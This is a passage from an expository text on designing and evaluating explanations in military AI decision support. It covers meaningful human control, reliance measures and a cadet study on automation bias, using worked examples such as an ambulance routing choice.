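1. Analyse the decision, including who makes it and how much time they have.
2. Find the point at which a person must be able to disagree with the software.
3. Specify what that person must know at that point.
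4. Choose an explanation that provides it.
5. Attach an action to the explanation.
6. Test the design with people who do the job.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO warn in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that no simple checklist can capture this kind of work. They expect designers to go through analysis, design and evaluation several times, so a team may have to return to analysis after a failed test.

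Suppose an aid post has three wounded soldiers, one of whom must reach a surgeon within an hour. Software recommends a route for the ambulance, and a coordinator at the post decides. The river road takes 35 minutes, with a 2% chance of attack. The ridge road takes 50 minutes, with a 1% chance. The software recommends the river road.

### Analysing the decision

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking who makes moral decisions and when, what they know at the time, and how much time pressure they face. They count any decision that affects human values as moral. The choice of route qualifies, because a longer drive is worse for the patients, while a more dangerous one also puts the crew at risk.

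The analysis may reveal that someone has already made part of the decision. Suppose the software recommends the route with the lowest cost, where

$$\text{cost} = \text{minutes of driving} + w \times \text{percentage chance of attack}$$

and the developers have set $w$ to 10. The river road then costs 35 + 20 = 55, and the ridge road costs 50 + 10 = 60. If $w$ were 20, the costs would be 75 and 70, and the software would recommend the ridge road. The recommendation therefore depends on how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to reduce the chance of attack by one percentage point. The developers chose that number, perhaps without asking a medic or a commander.

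Designers also have to find out what the people involved mean by "control". The repertory grid is an interview technique that lets them answer in their own terms. The interviewer shows someone three systems and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. The person might answer that people steer a car and a remotely piloted drone continuously, but give an anti-radar munition all its instructions before launch. This provides a scale from continuous control to control in advance. The interviewer repeats the question with other sets of three until the person offers no new scales. The person then rates every system on every scale from 1 to 5.

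In a 2025 study, researchers at TNO and two Australian institutions used this technique with 12 experts and eight systems. The experts produced 156 scales. Even after similar ones were merged, no scale appeared in all 12 interviews. On average, two experts shared 18% of the scales that either had used. Autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control came up often, but the experts disagreed about how to apply ideas such as trust and training. Only one of the 12 came from the military, so the study provides little evidence of how soldiers think.

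For the commander in the evacuation, control may mean setting $w$; for the coordinator, choosing the road; and for the driver, being free to turn back. A requirement that "a human stays in control" does not specify which of these the engineers should build.

Value-sensitive design starts from what matters to the people a system will affect, and looks for situations in which their values conflict. Van Diggelen and colleagues tried it with eight soldiers and a simulated dog-shaped robot that helped them search for victims after an explosion. The soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality, then returned a week later to discuss the values involved. Some did not want to control the robot by approving many of its activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The team turned these comments into requirements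 to limit communication and to show the robot's location and activity. The team recommends involving ethicists and representatives of civilians, but mentions only soldiers at its own workshop.

A similar workshop for the evacuation might show that ambulance crews accept more risk when a patient is dying than when all three are stable. The software would then need a different $w$ for each case.

The ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) Lab Defence, a Dutch public-private consortium, is adapting value-sensitive design to military AI. According to Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, the lab combines this method with explainable algorithms and human-machine teaming, and uses case studies such as semi-autonomous robots. ELSA labs must involve businesses, government, researchers and the public. The lab wants to become an independent adviser that assesses each system in its context, because it does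 not expect standard answers about which systems are acceptable. These aims are not yet evidence that the approach produces better systems.

### Where a person must be able to disagree

While the medics load the patients, the coordinator has about four minutes to change the plan without losing time. The two routes share the first five minutes of road, so the driver can still switch at the fork. The river road crosses a bridge ten minutes after the fork. If the bridge is closed, the ambulance has to drive ten minutes back and then 45 minutes along the ridge, so it arrives after 70 minutes, too late for the patient who has an hour. The explanation must therefore reach the coordinator during loading, and any later news must reach the driver before the fork.

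Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For example, the commander and a senior medic could set $w$ the day before, and the coordinator could still change the route during loading.

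Designers can record such choices as team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of who does what and when. The patterns mark which tasks are moral and assign each task to people, machines or both. In one pattern, a person and a machine carry out a moral task together. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of software that analyses courses of action, and suggest explainable AI to keep the person from trusting the software too much or too little. In another pattern, a drone patrols by itself until a supervisor sees that it is filming civilians and decides whether their privacy matters more than a thorough search. People can also settle that question beforehand by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. The evacuation fits a pattern that combines rules made in advance with a human decision just before the action.

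Assigning someone a task in a diagram does not ensure that they can do it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against designs like a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The evacuation software would have the same flaw if it waited until the closed bridge to ask the ambulance driver for a decision.

### What that person must know

Designers of human-machine teams often require a system to be observable, predictable and directable, so that people can see what it is doing and what information it is using, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer 14 rules of thumb on similar themes. They drew on 120 articles and revised the rules after 21 practitioners, in two groups, used them to evaluate technologies. They say testing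 is still needed to establish whether the rules improve designs.

One rule is that displays should show which data both the software and its users have, which only one of them has, and which neither has. In the example, both the software and the coordinator have the patients' details. Only the software has the positions of other military vehicles, and only the coordinator has heard on the radio that refugees are heading for the bridge. Neither has any information about mines on the ridge road.

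Another rule requires displays to help users notice when the software is wrong about the world, even if the software cannot detect the error itself. A display can do this by showing the assumption most likely to be out of date, such as "Bridge open, reported six hours ago". To predict what the software will do, the coordinator also needs to know whether it will alert the driver if the bridge closes.

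The way the software summarises its predictions matters too. Suppose the bridge has a one-in-five chance of being closed. Leaving attacks aside, the river road takes 42 minutes on average (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 70), compared with 50 minutes for the ridge road. A display that showed only averages would favour the river road, although the patient would arrive too late one time in five. The coordinator needs to see the patient's chance of reaching the surgeon within the hour by each route.

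### Recommendation, evidence or questions

The table shows three ways to present this information to the coordinator.

| Arrangement | What the coordinator sees | What it asks of their time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | "Take the river road", with the reasons for it | Least: one recommendation to read and judge |
| Hypothesis-driven support | Evidence for and against whichever road the coordinator proposes | More: another round of reading for each road |
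| Reflection machine | A question, such as "What will the driver do if the bridge is closed?" | Varies: a good answer may need new information |

Showing the recommendation before the reasons is quick, but the reasons may persuade people without helping them judge the recommendation. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong. The participants' accuracy did not meaningfully change. People may also skim an explanation when they already agree with the advice. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when these confirmed their first choice.

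Designers can make people think first by hiding the AI's recommendation until they have made a provisional decision, which is one form of "cognitive forcing". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites experiments in which such measures slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance. Participants liked the more effective designs least. Experts may also stick too firmly to their first answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

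Miller proposes hypothesis-driven support, which he also calls "evaluative AI". He explains it by comparing two friends. Bluster always tells you the answer and then defends it, while Prudence, who represents evaluative AI, asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that Bluster's approach fixes people's attention on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better than those who fixated on one.

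Le and colleagues built a system of this kind. It gives each piece of evidence $x$ a score for or against a hypothesis $h$:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive score supports the hypothesis and a negative score counts against it. Suppose the coordinator proposes the river road, which depends on the hypothesis that the bridge is open. The software finds that no military vehicle has crossed the bridge in the past hour. If the probability of this is 0.2 when the bridge is open and 1 when it is closed, the score is log 0.2, or about −1.6. If the bridge had a 5% chance of being closed before this evidence, it would now have about a 21% chance.

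Le and colleagues tested their system on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether 12 houses would have a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. People who saw its recommendation and the evidence behind it agreed with 74% of the wrong predictions. Those who saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation, agreed with only 53%. However, they also disagreed with more of the correct predictions, 24% compared with 18%. The two groups took about the same time.

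When a model is wrong half the time, any design that makes people more sceptical has an advantage. If the same rates held for a better model, the benefit would disappear once it was right about three-quarters of the time. Beyond that point, people would lose more by rejecting good advice than they would gain by avoiding bad advice. The system also cannot protect people from misleading evidence. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price, and everyone who used the hypothesis-driven version chose that price.

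Other results are less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against did no better than those who had no AI. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and just 63% of them opened the evidence every time.

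Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether word puzzles contained a particular theme. People given hypothesis-driven support took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a recommendation alone, with no significant difference in accuracy. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to answer "yes" than people without AI, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group needed about as much evidence as people without AI. Needing less evidence is not always worse, since people without AI leaned towards "no", but it would be dangerous if it led a coordinator to accept too readily that a road was safe.

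These experiments used members of the public and low-stakes tasks, so they are weak evidence about military staff. Miller himself recommends hypothesis-driven support for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. Four minutes is probably too short for the coordinator to use it, but the staff could use it the evening before to compare the roads. During loading, the coordinator could then see a recommendation, its most doubtful assumption and the best alternative.

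Reflection machines keep the recommendation but add questions about the user's reasoning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives examples, including medical versions that ask doctors whether other interpretations exist or draw attention to an unusual patient. Jovchevski and colleagues hope such questions will make people less likely to follow software when it contradicts evidence they have already seen. They accept that users need at least some spare time and may come to click through compulsory questions out of habit. Jalaeian and colleagues rank an interruption that users must acknowledge as more assertive than a recommendation, and advise designers to weigh the harm a misleading one could do.

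Jovchevski and colleagues think reflection machines carry less risk of automation bias than other software, partly because they display questions instead of stating facts. But a question also directs attention, so a coordinator in a hurry who is shown a question about the bridge may never think about mines on the ridge.

There is little evidence so far on which questions work. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) developed a set of questions for clinical decisions and discussed them briefly with two medical and three educational researchers. This feedback can help show whether the questions seem relevant, but not whether doctors who answer them make better decisions.

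When there is time for a longer exchange, the person and the software can discuss each part of a decision separately. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and Zheng, 2024) describes a system in which both assess each part, discuss where they differ, and can then update their decisions. A language model handles the conversation and passes on information from a specialised model. In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, people relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than with conventional explainable AI. In the evacuation, the coordinator could use this method when planning the evening before, accepting the software's driving times and disputing only its estimate of the risk of attack.

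### Giving the person something to do

Suppose the screen shows that the bridge report is six hours old, and the coordinator doubts that the bridge is still open. If the only button is "Confirm", the coordinator cannot act on that doubt, just as the targeting officer could not remove one vehicle from the list. The ambulance takes the same road it would have taken without the explanation, and the log now shows that the coordinator saw the warning and approved the route anyway.

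The coordinator needs to be able to query, change and reject the advice. To query it, they could ask a patrol near the bridge. The driver reaches the fork nine minutes after loading begins, so if the patrol takes six minutes to reply, the answer will come after the four minutes of loading but can still reach the driver in time. To change the advice, the coordinator could mark the bridge as closed and have the software plan again. To reject it, they could choose the ridge road even if the software still favours the river.

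Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max as an extreme case of software that did not defer to people. Its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and two crashes killed 346 people. Knowing why the software did this could have helped the pilots only if they could also stop it.

Jalaeian and colleagues also advise that users' workload should not force them to rely on automation. A coordinator running five evacuations at once may be free to reject a route but have no time to find another.

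An organisation can also discourage people from using controls that work. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if operators have to justify every departure from a recommendation at length, disagreeing becomes a burden and they gradually stop challenging the software. The evacuation software could avoid this by asking the coordinator for a one-line reason for either accepting or rejecting the route.

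### Testing before building

Designers can test many of these choices before the software exists. A project for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory generated 65 ideas for supporting military planners and selected eight to develop further. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues describe how the team tested two early designs before committing major resources to development. Team members imitated any part of the software that was not ready.

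One prototype used a language model to identify who had an interest in an issue and how they might react, and it displayed the source text behind each description. A second program could suggest issues to examine, which planners could accept, refine or reject. Two former planners tried the prototype on the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. It took 10 to 15 minutes to produce its output, so they did other work while they waited. That delay is acceptable when planning a campaign but would make the tool useless to medics loading an ambulance. Both planners belonged to the research team, so other users might well react differently.

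The evacuation team could test paper versions of its screens by reading radio messages to experienced coordinators under time pressure. The bridge would be closed in some runs and open in others, so a coordinator who always distrusted the software would also make mistakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking participants afterwards whether they felt in control and whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate.

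Suppose the coordinators notice the old report and ask the patrol about it, but the answer arrives after the ambulance has left and appears only on the coordinators' screen. By the time they reach the driver by radio, the ambulance has passed the fork. The designers need to have the system send the patrol's answer directly to the driver as well, because a clearer explanation would not prevent this delay.

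## How is the quality of an explanation judged?

The trial with the ambulance coordinators would show whether a warning arrives in time, but not whether it matches what the software computed or leads coordinators to choose better roads. Each question needs its own measure, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

Developers seldom test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) reported such a test. Their search terms left out the common phrase "user study", so the true share is probably higher, though they point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. In many of the 128 papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, and 13 papers omitted the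 number of participants.

### Fidelity tests

A fidelity test compares the explanation with the model, without involving users. The tester removes the inputs listed as important in the explanation, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

In the earlier example, a vessel's threat score was 0.70 with its speed and heading, 0.20 without its speed and 0.30 without its heading. An explanation that ranks speed first passes the test, because removing speed lowers the score by 0.50 and removing heading lowers it by 0.40. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this fall "comprehensiveness" and pairs it with "sufficiency", the fall when the model keeps only the top inputs. With speed alone the vessel scores 0.30, a fall of 0.40, so speed is far from sufficient and the score depends on the combination of speed and heading.

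Some fidelity tests are too easy. One checks whether the credits add up to the whole change in the score. SHAP credits do this by design, so the tester learns nothing from a pass.

The most popular tests for heatmaps are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels one by one, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and a good heatmap makes the model's score fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests need a substitute for the missing pixels, such as black, an average colour or random noise, and this choice can determine which heatmap performs best.

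For example, suppose a model's output is 2 × speed + 5 × heading, and a vessel has a speed of 3 and a heading of 1. Setting the speed to zero lowers the output by 6, while setting the heading to zero lowers it by 5, so speed looks more important. But if the tester adds the same amount of noise to each input, the heading changes the output two and a half times as much as the speed does. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for simple models of this kind, different replacements favour different explanation methods. When they ran the deletion test on a standard image classifier, with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 images, the ranking of the methods again depended heavily on the replacement.

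Deletion and insertion also create pictures unlike any in the training data. A picture of a launcher with its middle blacked out may get a low score because it looks strange, rather than because the model has lost its evidence. Picard and colleagues tried existing ways of filling in the deleted areas, and none both removed the information and left an image that was normal for the model. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests are often poor at separating valid heatmaps from random ones. The test may therefore be partly why gradient-CAM heatmaps did no better than random maps in the study of AI-generated photographs.

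A heatmap that covers the right object may still not show what the classifier relied on. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warns that a heatmap can cover more of a tumour without the classifier relying more on the tumour. Akter treats removal tests as complementary evidence, not as a definitive measure. A developer could reasonably require a heatmap to beat random maps under several kinds of replacement, but that would not establish whether an analyst could make sense of the heatmap.

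### Satisfaction and trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents two similar questionnaires, developed with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Independent researchers use the goodness checklist to judge whether an explanation has qualities such as clarity and precision. People who have worked with the system use the satisfaction scale to rate statements about the explanation, such as that it "has sufficient detail" or "seems complete".

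To test the scale, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. The scale can therefore probably detect a clearly poor explanation, but the test did not include explanations that read well but explain nothing.

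In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim a US state pension. After each answer, one group read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third group read none. In the test that followed, the average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, yet both groups were equally satisfied with the software.

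These explanations taught a skill to novices, and experts may be harder to satisfy with empty explanations. But military software could easily produce equally empty ones, such as "labelled as a launcher because its features match those of a launcher". Users can judge whether an explanation seems complete, but they usually can't tell what it left out. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

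Trust ratings have similar weaknesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, so an army that demanded high ratings might reject software that encouraged users to check the evidence.

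People may follow bad advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that users may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on one they distrust.

### Prediction tests

Users who understand a system should be able to predict what it will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, an officer might read that the software labelled an irrigation rig as a launcher because of its long boom, and then predict the label if the boom were folded. Counterfactual simulation is usually more informative, because in forward simulation an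 explanation that mentions a launch tube gives the label away.

Prediction tests need a baseline, since people can predict many outputs from common sense. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people make predictions before and after seeing the explanations, so the researchers can measure the improvement.

Some researchers save money by having a language model make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can make these predictions without using the explanation. The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour. The new explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An army could not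 learn from either result how well its own analysts would do.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend that users give a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. They also recommend more than one kind of test, citing a study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. Conversely, an officer who correctly predicts the software's mistakes may still perform poorly if there is no time to look for them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* for measuring how well the person and the AI perform together.

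### The two reliance ratios

To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They calculate two ratios from the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance is how often users who were wrong switch to correct advice:

$$\frac{\text{cases where the user starts wrong, the advice is right and the user ends right}}{\text{cases where the user starts wrong and the advice is right}}$$

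Relative self-reliance is how often users who were right resist wrong advice:

$$\frac{\text{cases where the user starts right, the advice is wrong and the user ends right}}{\text{cases where the user starts right and the advice is wrong}}$$

Suppose officers judge 100 vehicles, first by themselves and then with the software's advice. The table shows invented results for the same vehicles with and without explanations.

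| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct at the end, no explanations | Correct at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the user | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 85 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 81% to 85%. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 90% (18 of 20), but relative self-reliance falls from 40% (4 of 10) to 20% (2 of 10). The officers have become more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, and accuracy improves because correct advice is more common.

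Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 65 cases in which the officer and the AI were both right, because nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the AI or already agreed with it. If those cases counted, officers without explanations would appear to accept correct advice 91% of the time (77 of 85), although they accepted it in only 60% of the cases where it could have helped them.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the 20 vehicles in the second row are launchers that officers first took for irrigation rigs, and the ten in the third row are rigs that the software labels as launchers. With explanations, officers miss two launchers instead of eight, but they wrongly approve eight rigs as targets instead of six. Missing six fewer launchers is worth wrongly approving two more rigs only if approving a rig is less than three times as bad as missing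 a launcher. A commander who expects farmers to be beside the rigs may think approving one is much worse than that.

The benefit also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose the fighting moves to farmland, so that the AI alone is right in 10 cases and the user alone is right in 20. If the two ratios stay the same, officers get 79 cases right without explanations and 78 with them. In the first test, this risk was visible in the fall in relative self-reliance but not in total accuracy.

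Real experiments have found similar patterns, though not always such large ones. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Explanations that highlighted influential words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). Average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often with explanations that used examples than with ones that listed features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than with no explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice,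 but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

The two ratios require people to decide before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing that may make them more critical. If the finished system shows its recommendation first, officers may resist wrong advice less often than they did in the test. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide first, and 20 used novices.

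### Joint performance, time and workload

Joint performance is how often the person and the AI together reach the right decision. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the two do better together than either would alone. In the invented example, the officers alone get 75 cases right and the software alone gets 85. With explanations the officers also get 85 right, so they do no better than if they had approved everything without looking. The participants in the hotel experiment did not meet this standard either. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations of the AI's advice.

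Joint performance can also fall if explanations take too long to read. Suppose officers need 20 seconds per vehicle without explanations and 30 seconds with them. In half an hour without explanations, they would judge 90 vehicles and get about 73 right. With explanations, they would judge only 60 and get 51 right. If there are only 60 vehicles to judge, officers do better with the explanations. A test report should therefore give the time per decision along with the accuracy.

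Researchers often measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. It is among the tools in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, so they did not depend on ratings alone. Low workload is not always a good sign, because officers who have stopped checking the advice will also find the task easy.

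### Whether users can act on what they learn

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose, and the teachers imagined placing a student in a computer science course. Each thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of a screen. The researchers compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions that might follow from them. The interviews produced 13 actions within a system and 17 outside it, compared with seven and six in an earlier framework that Mansi and Riedl (2023) drew from published surveys in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*

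The other 30 actions are changes in what the user thinks, such as recognising another option or setting expectations about the outcome. The participants mentioned these far more often than the other two kinds of action. When asked what action some information would lead to, one doctor said it would increase trust, and added, "I know that's not an active verb."

The catalogue helps designers state in advance what users should do with each piece of information, and then check whether they do it. In the evacuation example, the age of the bridge report should lead the coordinator to ask a patrol about the bridge. If testers show an old report to 20 coordinators and only three ask a patrol, the display has failed, even if all 20 call the display clear.

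Counting changes of mind as actions makes sense, because people usually have to think differently before they act differently. But it makes the test easier to pass. The officer who could only accept or refuse the whole list could pass just by recognising other options. To measure agency, testers should separately count actions that affect the result. The study also used a screen that did not respond and recorded only what people said they would do, so it cannot show what they would do at work.

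### Measuring agency itself

Psychologists measure the feeling of control directly, by asking people how far they caused an outcome, and indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. In a typical experiment, people press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the delay. They tend to judge the delay as shorter when they chose to press the key. Researchers disagree about whether this effect reflects a sense of agency or only a belief that one event caused another. An officer who approves a list without understanding it could still score high on both measures, because the officer did press the button.

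Hoffman and colleagues describe a more demanding test, "retrospection" tasks, in which people explain their reasoning after the event, sometimes while watching a recording of what they did. Researchers can count how many of the ideas in an expert's account also appear in the user's. The method takes a lot of work, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They may also invent reasons, like the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

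Testers can check officers' stated reasons against their behaviour. If officers say they approved a target because of a radar signal, testers can include an otherwise matching case without the signal. Officers who approve that case just as readily, and give some other reason, were probably not relying on the signal. Hint tests on language models use the same idea.

Overrides are the most direct evidence that a person can affect a system, but a simple count is misleading. In the example of 100 vehicles, officers without explanations override the software 12 times and are right four times. With explanations, they override it four times and are right twice. The share of justified overrides rises from a third to a half, even though officers reject only half as much wrong advice. Testers therefore need to know how many errors the officers could have caught. They also need to confirm that each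 override took effect, for example that the vehicle came off the strike list.

These measures correspond roughly to the three parts of the AutoPractices definition. Prediction tests measure understanding and foresight, stated reasons and decision times provide evidence about deliberation, and overrides that take effect show an ability to act. Testers should report results for each part separately, because an average could hide a complete failure in one.

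### What a military acceptance test should add

Before an army accepts a system, it should test the explanations on the people who will use them, at the speed they will work. If the procedure allows 20 seconds per vehicle, results from officers who had two minutes are of little use. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) already applied the two reliance ratios to people under pressure, so testers would not need a new measure. Running the same cases at two speeds would show how much of the explanations' benefit is lost when time is short.

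Testers should also degrade the data during the test, for example by removing the radar feed, supplying images from unfamiliar terrain or using a six-hour-old report. They should record whether the explanation reveals the problem and whether officers then change their decisions. An explanation that indicates the same confidence with and without the radar feed has failed, even if the label is correct.

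Tests must include deliberately wrong advice, because good software makes few mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, 100 ordinary cases contain only about five errors, and officers may have evidence against just two or three of them. The fall from four to two in the invented example could easily be due to chance. But if half the advice is wrong, as in the hotel experiment, users may become much more suspicious than they would be at work. It is better to use many officers and few planted errors. Forty officers who each meet five planted errors in 100 cases would have up to 200 chances in total to resist wrong advice.

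The explanations for the planted errors should read as well as the others, since a clumsy one would reveal the error. Testers should also pair some correct advice with a faulty explanation. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends the reliance ratios to such cases. An officer who rejects correct advice because its explanation is nonsense has read the explanation carefully but still made the wrong decision, and the score should record both.

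The army should set its pass marks before the test, including a separate minimum for resisting advice that would endanger civilians. Otherwise an overall score of 85% could hide the two additional rigs. Some planted errors should come late in a long exercise, because an officer who has seen 500 correct labels may check the next one less carefully than on the first day. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. The army should repeat the test after every major software update.

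## Do explanations improve soldiers' use of AI advice?

Most experiments on explained advice have used members of the public, who judged hotel reviews or house prices and had little to lose. Soldiers are trained to decide under pressure and they answer to superiors, so they may treat a machine's advice differently. Only a few researchers have tested how soldiers use AI advice. In two of the main studies, soldiers received advice without explanations. These studies provide a baseline for testing whether soldiers use advice better when it is explained.

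### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report an experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compare the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

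Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some rounds had no suggestion. About half the suggestions were wrong. Each came with a statement that the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, but with no reason for the suggestion.

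Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

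The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that distrust was much more common than deference in both groups. But they count anyone who does not switch answers as rejecting the advice, and their totals suggest that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

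If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If their first answers were as accurate in the later rounds, they were already right in about 199 of the 258, and rejected useful advice in only 30 of the remaining 59. That would still be a large share, but assuming a slightly different accuracy would change it greatly. The reliance ratios avoid this problem by counting only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.

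Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they feel sure of it, without distrusting the AI. They also note that the experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. Such errors matter for software that ranks targets, since a user may never look at an entry near the bottom of the list.

The cadets' better resistance to wrong advice is a sounder result, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The public sample answered before ChatGPT and similar products had become familiar. They also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference. Fewer than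 half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

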